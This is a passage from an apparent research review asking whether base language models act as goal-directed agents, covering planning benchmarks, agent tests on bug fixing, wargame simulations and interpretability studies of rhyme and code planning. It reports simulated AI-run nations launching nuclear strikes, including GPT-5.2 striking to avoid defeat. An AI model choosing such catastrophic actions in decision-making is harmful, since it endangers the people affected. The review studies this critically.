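Base models did far worse when they had to write a whole plan at once. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) used Blocksworld, where the task is to stack colored blocks in a given order by moving one at a time. The prompt explained the rules and gave one solved problem. Software then checked whether the model's plan for a new problem would work.

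The original GPT-3 and BLOOM, both base models, solved 6 of 600 problems and 4 of 250, respectively. Instruct-GPT3 (text-davinci-002), trained with a variant of SFT, solved 41 of 600. Of 50 people who tried one problem each, 39 succeeded. Post-training may have helped, but Instruct-GPT3's success rate was still much closer to GPT-3's than to the people's.

In one easier version of the task, the new problem was the solved example with its goals listed in a different order, so copying the example's plan was enough. GPT-3 got 77% right. In another, the model needed only the first part of the example's plan, and GPT-3 got none of 600 right, while Instruct-GPT3 got 17%. This is what we would expect if GPT-3 tended to copy the whole plan without checking whether the blocks were already in place. Recognizing that a goal has been reached is a basic part of pursuing it, and the ReAct program did some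 of this for PaLM by ending each game once the task was complete.

The comparison with PaLM can't isolate the effect of feedback, because the models and tasks also differ. The post-trained model also doesn't consistently outperform the base model on Blocksworld. When an unexpected event moved a block and the model had to replan, GPT-3 solved 47 of 600 problems and Instruct-GPT3 solved 40.

Dutta and Hsiao (2024) compare base and post-trained models as agents more closely in *Towards Autonomous Agents*. They gave several small open models the ReAct prompts for ALFWorld and let each run for 12 hours. The base model Gemma-2-9B completed 25 of 62 tasks (40%), and its instruction-tuned version completed 37 of 59 (about 63%). But base Mistral-7B completed 28%, slightly more than the 26% its instruction-tuned version completed. If we treat the tasks as independent, the 95% interval for Gemma's gain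 from post-training is about 5 to 40 percentage points, while the difference for Mistral could easily be due to chance.

### Recent agent benchmarks on base models

Few researchers have run agent benchmarks on base models. As recently as October 2025, Qin, Xi and colleagues considered it infeasible to have base models carry out realistic multi-turn tasks from start to finish. Their benchmark, *APTBench*, instead turns records of successful agents into multiple-choice and completion questions, such as which step should come next. These questions test only part of what an agent needs, because a model can choose a sensible next step in another agent's work without being able to recover from its own mistakes.

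A year later, several of the same researchers tested base models on complete tasks in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They presented each task as a work log for the model to continue, with a section of thinking, a command and the command's output at every step. The log opened with the first few steps of an instruction-tuned model's attempt at the same task. The researchers checked that these steps did not give away the solution, and they gave every base model the same opening.

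Six base models attempted the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which require fixing bugs in real software. Each model attempted every task eight times with each of two agent programs, SWE-agent and OpenHands.

| Base model | Average success, SWE-agent | Average success, OpenHands | Tasks solved in all eight SWE-agent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.1% | 4.7% | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 4.0% | 0 |
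| GLM-4.5 | 16.0% | 19.7% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 33.0% | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2% | 39.2% | 67 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7% | 37.5% | 82 |

The best of these base models could often find a bug, edit the code and submit a working repair, but they were much less reliable than a reader would expect from their average scores. With SWE-agent, MiMo-V2.5 solved 59.4% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but it solved only about a quarter of those tasks in all eight.

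The program also gave the models more help than ReAct gave PaLM. The opening steps showed how a competent agent starts and sometimes which files might matter. Some base models tried to submit their work before changing any code, so the program rejected the first such attempt and reminded the model to edit a file. It gave one similar hint when a model kept repeating an action. These hints contained no solutions, but they helped keep the model on task. The early submissions are easier to explain as prediction, since work logs often end with a submission, than as the behavior of an agent that wanted the bug fixed.

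### Instruction data inside pretraining

In the same study, Qin and colleagues tested checkpoints of a model they had trained themselves, which gives unusually direct evidence of how pretraining data affects the score. After the second stage of pretraining, which included some instruction data but no records of agents at work, the model solved 10.15% of the SWE-bench tasks per attempt. The third stage added text resembling such records, and the score rose to 27.30%. Two further stages raised it only to 30.65%.

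The third stage also increased the length of text the model trained on from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, which would help with long tasks, so the new data may not explain the whole jump. But to the extent that the new data does explain it, the model's success is weak evidence of what it would have learned from ordinary web text.

Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, looked for a similar effect across seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. As in the experiment with the cruel Alex, Xu took the difference in a model's internal activity between two kinds of prompt and added it to the model's activity while it responded to a neutral request. Here, one kind of prompt asked for an analogy and the other for a technical explanation. The final score, out of 5, combined fluency, the quality of the analogy and how well the response addressed the request.

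The Gemma-2 base models scored between 1.36 and 1.88, and Xu calls them behaviorally inert. Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.35, and the Qwen-2.5 base models scored between 2.57 and 3.05, close to the 3.14 to 3.23 of their instruction-tuned versions. According to the developers' technical reports, Gemma-2's pretraining excluded instruction data, while Qwen-2.5's included it. Xu concludes that all the base models have the ability and that exposure to instructions makes it easier to use.

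This explanation is plausible, but Xu did not measure how much instruction data each model had seen, and the families differ in many other ways. The score also depends heavily on following instructions in general. It is a harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/f + 1/i},$$

where $a$, $f$ and $i$ are the ratings for analogy, fluency and instruction following. Gemma-2's base models scored about 1.2 for instruction following, so even perfect ratings for the other two would have given them only about 2.4. A low score may therefore mean that a model did not treat the prompt as a request, whatever it could do with analogies.

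Other results with the same Gemma-2 models support this reading. Gemma-2-9B completed 40% of Dutta and Hsiao's household tasks when the prompt contained two worked examples, and after An and colleagues trained it on responses alone, raters accepted most of its responses. A base model that seems unresponsive to a bare request can do quite well once the prompt or a little training establishes that a response should follow. Researchers who compare Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 using only bare requests risk mistaking a difference in familiarity with instructions for a difference in goals.

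## GPT-4-Base in a simulated international crisis

In the bug-fixing tests, a base model had one task, and a program checked whether it had succeeded. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4-Base much more freedom, putting it in charge of simulated countries that could negotiate, trade, arm or attack. They also ran four post-trained models through the same simulation. GPT-4-Base launched far more nuclear strikes than any of the others, but its moves look more like loose text prediction than the pursuit of any country's aims.

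### Eight countries run by one model

In each simulation, a single model controlled eight nations named after colors. Each nation was loosely based on a real country and had a short description of its history and aims. Orange, for example, wanted to regain its historic borders by any available means, while Yellow favored non-alignment and peaceful coexistence. The prompt also included ratings of each nation's aggression and willingness to use force. It described the model's actions as having real-world consequences and did not mention that this was a simulation.

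The simulation lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. On each turn, the model wrote private reasoning for a nation and then chose up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. It could also send any number of messages. All eight nations' moves took effect at the same time. GPT-3.5 then wrote a summary of the consequences to include in the next day's prompts, and software changed figures such as territory and military capacity by fixed amounts.

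Rivera and colleagues ran ten simulations for each model in each of three scenarios. One scenario began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack, and the neutral one with no incident. The post-trained models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama-2-70b-chat, all trained with some form of RLHF.

To measure escalation, the researchers weighted each action by severity and did not show the weights to the models. The weights were −2 for de-escalation, 0 for waiting or sending a message, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation such as a cyberattack, 28 for violent escalation such as an invasion, and 60 for a nuclear strike. A nation's daily score is the sum of its actions' weights.

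### Twenty nuclear strikes per simulation

The results for the neutral scenario were:

| Model | Non-violent escalation | Violent escalation | Nuclear strikes | Mean escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Base | 11.60% | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.10 |
| GPT-4 | 4.78% | 0% | 0% | 9.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.02% | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.87 |
| Claude 2.0 | 1.74% | 0.03% | 0% | 4.79 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 2.84% | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.44 |

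The percentages are shares of all the actions a model chose. GPT-4-Base's 7.08% amounts to about 20 nuclear strikes per simulation on average, compared with about one for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none in any scenario.

A policy brief on the study from Stanford HAI (2024) says that the most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one without RLHF, and takes this to show the importance of alignment techniques. That is true of the most severe actions but not of the study's own escalation score, on which GPT-3.5 came out slightly higher than GPT-4-Base in all three scenarios. The two models reached similar scores in different ways. GPT-4-Base made about 290 moves per simulation, and its nuclear strikes alone contributed

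$$\frac{20.4 \times 60}{8 \times 14} \approx 10.9$$

of its 19.1 points. GPT-3.5 made about twice as many moves, and strikes contributed less than one point. About half of its score came from milder moves, mainly posturing such as building up its forces.

### "We have it! Let's use it"

Rivera and colleagues published three of the reasons that GPT-4-Base gave before a full nuclear attack. In one, it wrote that many countries have nuclear weapons, that some people want to disarm them and that others like to posture, and concluded, "We have it! Let's use it." Another was "I just want to have peace in the world." The third was only a stated intention to escalate the conflict with Purple.

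GPT-4-Base often gave stranger reasons for other moves. It once wrote the opening text of *Star Wars*, and another time it addressed its plan to Morpheus, a character in *The Matrix*. It once copied the prompt's description of what the reasoning should contain. It also wrote "blahblah blahblah blah" before increasing Blue's military capacity, and "N/A" before having Blue attack White and reduce its own armed forces on the same day.

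By comparison, GPT-3.5 gave a recognizable strategic argument for a nuclear attack. Playing Red, it wrote that Purple's new nuclear weapons threatened Red's security and regional influence, and that a strike would remove the threat and make Red dominant. This argument connects the strike to Red's stated ambition to increase its influence and territory.

The researchers picked these examples because they were striking, so they don't show how often GPT-4-Base wrote nonsense. Rivera and colleagues also warn that a model's stated reasons probably don't accurately explain its choices. Still, the copied instructions are good evidence that GPT-4-Base sometimes failed to treat the prompt as a request, a familiar problem with base models. In those cases, it was very unlikely to be pursuing a national strategy.

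### Comparison with random choice

The study did not include a random baseline, but one can be calculated from its list of actions. Two of the 27 actions are nuclear, so a player choosing uniformly at random would pick a nuclear action 7.4% of the time. GPT-4-Base did so 7.08% of the time, with a 95% margin of error of ±1.65 percentage points.

| Severity | Actions on the list | Uniform random choice | GPT-4-Base, neutral scenario |
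|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent escalation | 6 | 22.2% | 11.6% |
| Violent escalation | 4 | 14.8% | 5.7% |
| Nuclear | 2 | 7.4% | 7.1% |

The close match on nuclear strikes is partly a coincidence, because GPT-4-Base chose the other two kinds of escalation at most about half as often as a random player would. Some of this difference arises because about a fifth of its moves were messages, which left fewer moves for everything else. Excluding messages, about 9% of its moves were nuclear, 7% were violent escalation and 15% were non-violent escalation. Random choice among the other 26 actions would give 7.7%, 15.4% and 23.1%. GPT-4-Base was therefore not choosing uniformly, since it avoided conventional attacks to some extent but did not avoid nuclear ones.

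The gap on nuclear strikes may be larger than this, because only nuclear-armed nations could launch them. In a sample GPT-4 run, five of the eight nations had nuclear weapons on day 3. They probably started with them, since none of the moves listed for the first two days was to acquire the weapons. If three nations never had the option to strike, the random rate across all eight would fall to about 4.6%, which is below the margin around GPT-4-Base's 7.08%. But the percentages are based on the actions that the models submitted, and the prompts for unarmed nations also listed the nuclear actions. If the percentages include attempted strikes by those nations, 7.4% is the right comparison. GPT-4-Base may also have armed more nations as the simulation went on.

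The order of the actions in the prompt could explain why GPT-4-Base chose nuclear strikes more often than conventional attacks. The two nuclear actions come last in the published prompts. Option bias is common in base models, and a mild bias toward later options would be enough to raise the number of nuclear strikes. Shuffling the actions would test this explanation.

If GPT-4-Base were choosing at random, the opening scenario should also make no difference, and it made very little. Nuclear strikes made up 7.08% of the model's moves in the neutral scenario, 7.09% after an invasion and 6.71% after a cyberattack. Its rate of violent escalation stayed between 5.4% and 6.4% across the three scenarios. Some post-trained models reacted more. Claude 2.0's rate of non-violent escalation rose from 1.7% in the neutral scenario to 6.3% after the invasion, and Llama-2-70b-chat's rate of violent escalation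 rose from 2.6% to 4.8%.

However, GPT-4-Base's escalation score in the neutral scenario rose from 10.8 on the first day to about 26.5 on day 8, and was about the same on day 14. A random player's score should stay roughly level unless the player starts making more moves. Something in the daily prompts, probably the summaries of earlier attacks, seems to have made severe actions more likely.

### War stories and national aims

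A model that only predicts text might well continue a story about war with more war. Rivera and colleagues suggest that all the models may have been biased toward escalation by academic writing on international relations, which pays more attention to how conflicts escalate than to how they calm down, but they did not test this. GPT-4-Base's escalation score rose over the 14 days, which fits text prediction, since each summary of an attack makes another attack a more natural continuation. But retaliation or a real attempt to defend a country would produce the same rise.

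The *Star Wars* and *Matrix* passages show that GPT-4-Base sometimes slipped into fiction, but not that fiction caused the violence. After the *Star Wars* text, it had Orange make a security agreement with Blue and begin formal peace talks. After addressing Morpheus, it had Red call for peace, seek arbitration with Purple and share intelligence with Orange. None of the three published reasons for nuclear attacks reads like a war novel.

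The evidence that GPT-4-Base pursued national aims is weaker still. If it had, Orange should have attacked far more often than Yellow. Rivera and colleagues report that models generally chose a similar mix of actions whichever nation they controlled. For the most severe actions, Blue, Orange, Purple and Red tended to be more violent than Green, Pink and Yellow. That fits the descriptions of Orange and Red, but Purple is supposed to promote peace and has one of the lowest aggression ratings. The pattern also combines results from several models, so it is weak evidence about GPT-4-Base in particular.

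The escalation score measures how severe a move is, not whether it helped the nation, so it can't establish whether the model pursued its nation's goals. A nuclear attack could serve Orange's aims. A full nuclear attack added 8 points to the attacker's territory, twice as many as an invasion, though it reduced the attacker's soft power, a measure of reputation and influence abroad, by 9 points. The same attack by Yellow would go against nearly everything in its description. Counting how often each nation's moves advanced its own aims would be a much better test of goal-directed behavior, and the researchers have released the data needed to do it.

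A more direct test would be to remove the national goals from the prompt. Rivera and colleagues did this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0, but not with GPT-4-Base. Severe actions fell significantly for GPT-3.5, which suggests that these actions depended partly on the goals in the prompt. If GPT-4-Base had kept striking at the same rate without national goals, that would have been strong evidence that it was not pursuing them.

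The results fit a model that gives some probability to nearly every action on the list. Such a model could launch many nuclear strikes without preferring nuclear war. With about 290 moves in a simulation, an average probability of only 3.5% for each of the two nuclear actions is enough to produce 20 strikes. The large base models in the survey studies also spread their probability widely when the format did little to favor one answer. GPT-4-Base was more sensitive to content than those models, but not enough to avoid the worst options.

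### Missing history and a missing aim

GPT-4-Base had less information than the other models because its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, was too small for the full prompt. The researchers left out the record of past actions and kept only the daily summaries. When they made the same change for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0, those models' escalation scores did not differ significantly.

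This check is less reassuring for a base model. A post-trained model can follow the instructions without the record of earlier moves, but a base model depends much more on examples in the prompt, as the experiments with ReAct and URIAL showed. Pages of earlier moves would have given GPT-4-Base examples of the format and of what each nation had been doing, so leaving them out may have made its choices more erratic.

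GPT-4-Base was the only base model in the study. Comparing it with GPT-4 is useful because the two are closely related, but GPT-4 was further trained both to follow instructions and to avoid harm. The drop from 20 strikes to none could therefore come from a better understanding of the task, an aversion to violence, or both. Testing a version of GPT-4 with instruction tuning but no safety training would help separate these explanations.

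*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4-Base in a game with a measurable aim. The game is a variant of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers compete for territory. Each year, players earn points equal to the number of key territories they hold minus the military units they keep. The prompt explained these rules, and one model played all seven powers. The researchers also ran games with random moves for comparison.

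Claude 2.0 and GPT-4 are the only models reported to have scored higher than random play. GPT-4-Base's absence from that list is some evidence that it could not pursue even an explicit aim in a game of this kind. But GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70b-chat are not on the list either, so post-training was not sufficient to beat random play. The score is also based on the product of all seven players' points, so it is zero if any one player has no points.

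### Nuclear escalation after post-training

Post-training does not reliably prevent nuclear strikes, even though GPT-4 launched none. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) found nuclear strikes in simulations with three much newer post-trained models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The study included no base model.

The models played 21 games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. The action did not have to match the announcement.

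At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and in 76% at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times only because the simulation randomly made some moves more severe than the player had chosen.

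These percentages aren't comparable with those for GPT-4-Base, because Payne counted games in which a nuclear move occurred, while Rivera and colleagues counted individual moves. Payne's games also rewarded escalation, since the side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A model playing to win therefore had a good reason to escalate, whereas nothing in the neutral scenario gave Yellow a reason to bomb anyone.

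GPT-5.2's behavior also depended much more on the circumstances. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight games with a deadline but in only one of the six without. On the final turn of one game, it wrote that it was behind, had no turns left to recover, and faced "certain strategic defeat" unless it used nuclear weapons. It then launched a limited strike and won. Changing strategy when the old one can no longer succeed is much closer to goal-directed behavior than anything GPT-4-Base did.

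Payne suggests that RLHF gives a model a high threshold for escalation, which a deadline can push it over, but acknowledges that this is impossible to prove without access to OpenAI's training details. A comparison with GPT-5.2's base model would help test it. The deadlines also came with different stories in the prompt. In one, failing to act first means certain destruction, and success requires "decisive nuclear action". A model only predicting what a leader in that story would do might well have launched the missiles too.

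## Planning ahead in Gemma-2-2B before and after instruction tuning

GPT-4-Base's stated reasons for its nuclear strikes revealed little about how it had chosen them. A model can produce purposeful-looking text by settling on the ending early and writing toward it, or just by finding a suitable next word each time. Researchers can sometimes tell which happened by examining and altering the network's internal activity while it writes. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) did this with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They concluded that the base model already plans and that tuning only makes it better at planning. Other studies support the claim that base models look ahead to some extent, but the Gemma experiment is too small and selective to show how much tuning changes this.

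### A rhyme chosen before the line

Rhyme is a convenient test of planning because the last word of a line must have a certain sound, and a model could choose that word at any point before writing it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its second line ended with "like a starving rabbit". Haiku could have improvised, choosing a word that fit and rhymed only when it reached the end of the line, or it could have planned, choosing "rabbit" first and then earlier words that led up to it.

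At each token, every layer of a network produces a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction, a fixed pattern of numbers, and ideally represents one concept, such as rabbits. Adding a feature's direction to the list, or subtracting it, steers the model much as the cruelty difference did in the experiment with Alex.

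Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool with 30 million features. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before Haiku started the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead, so the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. In a test on 25 poems, injecting a feature for a different word made Haiku end the line with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems. Haiku is a post-trained model, so these results can't show whether its planning came from pretraining or later training.

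### Two tests for a plan

Nainani and colleagues turned this idea into two criteria that apply to any later word, whether in a poem or in computer code.

A feature meets their future-token encoding criterion if it promotes a word the model will write later. To check this, they multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that converts the network's final activity into a score for every token. The feature passes if the later word is among the highest-scoring tokens, usually the top ten.

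The other criterion, precursor influence, is that the feature affects the path to that word. The researchers change the network's activity $h$ at an earlier token to

$$h' = h - \alpha W,$$

where $W$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength, and then let the model write on. The feature passes if the next token changes, at least one token between it and the later word changes, and the later word disappears from the text.

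A model counts as planning if the same feature meets both criteria. If a feature promotes the later word but makes a difference only immediately before that word, the model counts as improvising.

Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a prompt of 100 tokens gives more than 40 million combinations of layer, feature and token. The researchers therefore narrowed the search in steps:

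1. For the token that the model is about to write, they find a small set of features that preserves at least 60% of the original prediction when all other features are set to zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
2. They keep the features that promote some later word, and group those at the same layer and token that promote the same word. A group has about 50 members on average.
3. They subtract each whole group at several strengths. A group is a candidate for planning if it passes the test of precursor influence and the new text still makes sense.
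4. Within each remaining group, they work backward to find the earliest feature whose removal still deletes the later word.
5. They test the other features again immediately before the later word. Features that matter only there count as improvisation.

They leave a case unclassified if the subtraction produces nonsense or if the later word already appears in the prompt, since the model could be copying it.

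The tuned Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria, and the features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last word. Gemma therefore seems to have improvised its rhyme, unlike Haiku, which planned ahead. Both models had been post-trained, so post-training alone is not enough to produce rhyme planning.

### Two plans for one formula

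One of the coding tasks asks for a function that computes the $n$th tetrahedral number, which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid $n$ layers high. The correct formula is

$$T(n) = \frac{n(n+1)(n+2)}{6},$$

so the fifth tetrahedral number is $5 \times 6 \times 7 / 6 = 35$. The tuned model wrote this formula. When it was about to write the opening bracket, some features already promoted the "2" in $(n+2)$. After the researchers suppressed them, the model instead wrote a function that adds 1 to the previous tetrahedral number, which gives 5 where the answer should be 35.

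The base model also had features that promoted "2", but other features promoted a minus sign. It wrote $1 + 2(n-1)$, which gives 9 for the fifth number. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the base model wrote the correct formula.

This is better evidence than the tuned model's failure, because general damage to a network is unlikely to produce a correct formula. But it doesn't quite establish that the base model had two plans. If the two formulas were almost equally likely, any small disturbance at the right moment might have switched the model from one to the other.

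A more serious problem is that Nainani and colleagues trace the tuned model's plan for "2" to a feature on the word "find", which comes before "nth tetrahedral number" in the prompt. The network's activity at a token can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so a feature at "find" can't be part of a plan for this formula. The feature may promote "2" for an unrelated reason, and subtracting it may remove the formula by disrupting later processing. The paper's appendix also lists the suppressed token as "1", not "2". This may be a misprint, but it matters because "1" already appears in the prompt.

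The precursor influence test is also easier to pass than its three conditions suggest. When the next token changes from a bracket to the function's name, the rest of the formula is likely to change too, and the "2" disappears. A feature that only helped select the bracket could therefore pass if it also promoted "2". It is harder to pass by accident when the test injects a different word and checks whether the model leads up to it, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Haiku.

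### What 24 coding tasks can show

The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python problems with unit tests. Nainani and colleagues kept the problems that the tuned model solved, ran their procedure on the first 60 and could classify 24 of them. They then gave those 24 to the base model.

| How the tuned model solved the task | Solved by tuned model | Solved by base model |
|---|---|---|
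| Planning | 13 of 13 | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Improvisation | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 (100%) |

The researchers ran the same procedure on the base model and found planning on many of the 13 planning tasks, though they don't report how many. In some failures, the base model seemed to plan toward the wrong word. For example, one task was to form the largest number possible from a list of digits. The tuned model planned to sort the digits, while the base model planned toward "max" and never sorted them. From cases like this, Nainani and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it.

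The base model's six failures were all on planning tasks. If they had fallen at random among the 24 tasks, this would have happened only about 1.3% of the time, so the base model probably does fail more often on planning tasks. But those tasks may have been harder, in which case a model that is worse at programming would fail more of them whether or not it planned ahead.

The task selection also favors the tuned model, which could not score below 100% because the researchers had removed every problem it failed, including any that the base model could solve. The "planning" label describes what the tuned model did, so the base model may have improvised on some of the seven tasks it solved. With only 13 tasks, the 95% interval around the base model's 54% runs from about 29% to 77%. The procedure also left 36 of the 60 tasks unclassified, and classifying them could easily have changed the results.

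The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the base model. Researchers have found that such autoencoders usually work on tuned versions too, but some mismatch is possible. Nainani and colleagues also acknowledge that, for some features that met both criteria, only one of the ten most promoted tokens was related to the task.

Gemma-2's pretraining excluded instruction data, so any planning in the base model is less likely to come from contamination with such data. It is therefore plausible that instruction tuning doesn't create planning in this model, but the evidence is a handful of cases, and the tetrahedral example shows how uncertain a single case can be.

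### Rhymes in larger base models

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for the kind of rhyme planning seen in Haiku in four small base models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, and Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Steering at the line break had a strong but brief effect. In one set of tests on Gemma, the injected word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but it did not affect the rhyme. For example, injecting "around" typically produced lines like "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ended with the poem's own rhyme.

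A dictionary of features might miss a plan, so Jacopin also ran a test that didn't use a dictionary. It used pairs of poems whose first three lines were identical except for the last word of the third. Jacopin copied all of Gemma's internal activity at the line break from one poem into the other, then had the model write the fourth line. If a plan for the rhyme had been stored there, the new line should have used the other poem's rhyme. This happened in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was copied, a difference that could be due to chance. The base Gemma seems to lack a rhyme plan at the point where Haiku has one. But it rhymed in only 20% to 42% of lines in poems of this kind, so there may have been few plans to find.

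The evidence for planning is stronger in larger models. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base and instruction-tuned versions. They steered each model at a single token, using the difference in its average activity between lines ending in two different sounds. For example, when steered toward "-ight", Gemma2 9B wrote "bathed in a golden light" instead of "where true joy will sing".

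Steering on the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. This alone is weak evidence of planning, because steering may make the model treat the first line as if it ended in a different sound. A model that improvised would then rhyme with that sound when it reached the end of the next line.

Steering at the line break is more informative because it leaves the rhyming word itself unchanged. It had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, in both the base and tuned versions. So even without post-training, some larger models seem to carry information about the coming rhyme at the line break, as Haiku does.

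Maar and colleagues also tested whether models wrote the middle of a line to set up its rhyme. They removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. All the models produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance. Shared subject matter could explain part of this, because a first line ending in "night" makes a second line about light more likely. Tuned models generally rhymed better than their base versions and showed stronger signs of planning, which fits the view that tuning improves an existing ability.

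Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, were more doubtful that models plan rhymes. They studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, mostly in their tuned versions. Steering could change the rhyme in the larger models, but the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did. They found clearer evidence of planning one or two tokens ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Only the models with at least 14 billion parameters reliably chose "an". Suppressing features for the planned noun made the 14-billion-parameter model worse at this.

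Hanna and Ameisen then gave similar tasks to the base versions. At 1.7 billion parameters and above, the base models chose "an" correctly somewhat more often than the tuned ones. The tuned models did much better at choosing "is" over "are" when the answer to a small arithmetic problem was 1. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the training data, since the "an" task resembles ordinary text and instruction tuning heavily emphasizes mathematics. Tuning can thus improve planning on one task and slightly weaken it on another. Nainani and colleagues could not have found this with the tasks they selected.

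### Why a predictor prepares for later words

It may seem odd that a model trained to predict the next token should look any further ahead. The reason is that later positions can read the network's internal activity at earlier ones. Training therefore adjusts the processing at each token partly to improve later predictions. If $\ell_j$ is the penalty at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as used at position $i$, the gradient that drives training is

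$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j.$$

The terms with $j > i$ reward the network for computing something at one token that will help at a later one.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish this deliberate preparation, which they call pre-caching, from "breadcrumbs", computations that help with the current prediction and also turn out to be useful later. To measure pre-caching, they trained "myopic" models without the $j > i$ terms and compared them with normally trained ones. None of their language models had post-training.

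In an artificial numerical task designed to require preparation, normally trained models had errors between 0.003 and 0.1. Myopic models had errors around 1, not much better than the 1.26 that a model would get by always answering zero. So prediction training can produce preparation when the task requires it.

Ordinary text seems to require much less planning ahead. With a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design, the average penalty was 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training. The increase is equivalent to giving the correct token about 11% less probability. A model that could not use information from earlier tokens scored 5.33. Using earlier tokens therefore lowered the penalty by 2.05 in the normal model, and the myopic model still got 94% of that benefit, mostly from breadcrumbs.

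The gap grew with size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues further trained existing Pythia models, so the gap might have grown partly because larger models are harder to adapt to myopic training. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, a 2026 study of Gemma 2, is consistent with the GPT-2 result. In that study, pre-cached features contributed less to predicting tokens up to five places ahead than features that were directly useful for the current prediction.

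How far ahead a model prepares also depends on what it has to predict. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes models trained on artificial tasks. Their internal activity mainly reflected the next few tokens for strings generated by a grammar, but contained information about much later tokens for path-finding problems.

A comparison of base and RLHF versions of Llama 2 could be read as evidence that post-training greatly increases planning. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that the RLHF model's internal activity predicted its next few tokens better than the base model's did. Across 100 responses to the same prompt, RLHF models also repeated long passages in the same order. On average, about a quarter of the responses shared a passage roughly a sentence long. Li and colleagues call this an implicit blueprint.

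But repetitive text is easier to predict whether or not a model has planned it. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model always wrote the same token, its future tokens would be perfectly predictable without any planning. Information about later text counts as a plan only if it affects what the model writes on the way to that text, and Li and colleagues did not test this by changing the model's internal activity.

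### A planned word and a goal in the world

Haiku's rhyming is goal-directed in a small way, by the standard of reaching the same outcome when circumstances change. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku still made the rhyme by using "habit". The tuned Gemma did not recover like this on the tetrahedral task. Without the "2", it wrote a wrong function, although there are other correct ways to compute the answer.

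Even Haiku's rhyme is only a property of the next few words, and the first line of the couplet already called for it. An accurate predictor of poetry should also plan rhymes even if it is indifferent to outcomes, because poets plan theirs. To have a goal in the world, a model would have to steer toward an outcome outside the text, detect whether it happened, and do something else if it didn't. The rhyme and coding experiments don't test for this.

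Pretraining gives a model little reason to develop such a goal. The essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this training "consequence-blind" because nothing the model does affects the text it trains on. A base model can learn to prepare for the word "rabbit", but pretraining never rewards it for making a document turn out a particular way. The essay adds that training is no longer consequence-blind when models train on text written by AI.

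During pretraining, a model also never has to continue from its own mistakes. If it predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies the correct "an". Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, argue that this practice, known as teacher forcing, can prevent a model from learning to predict accurately at all on some kinds of task. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output could create more pressure to plan, because a poor early token stays in the text and the model has to continue from it. Planning of this kind might not be visible in the output, unlike the subgoals and backtracking that models write out in their reasoning.

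## Reinforcement learning applied directly to base models

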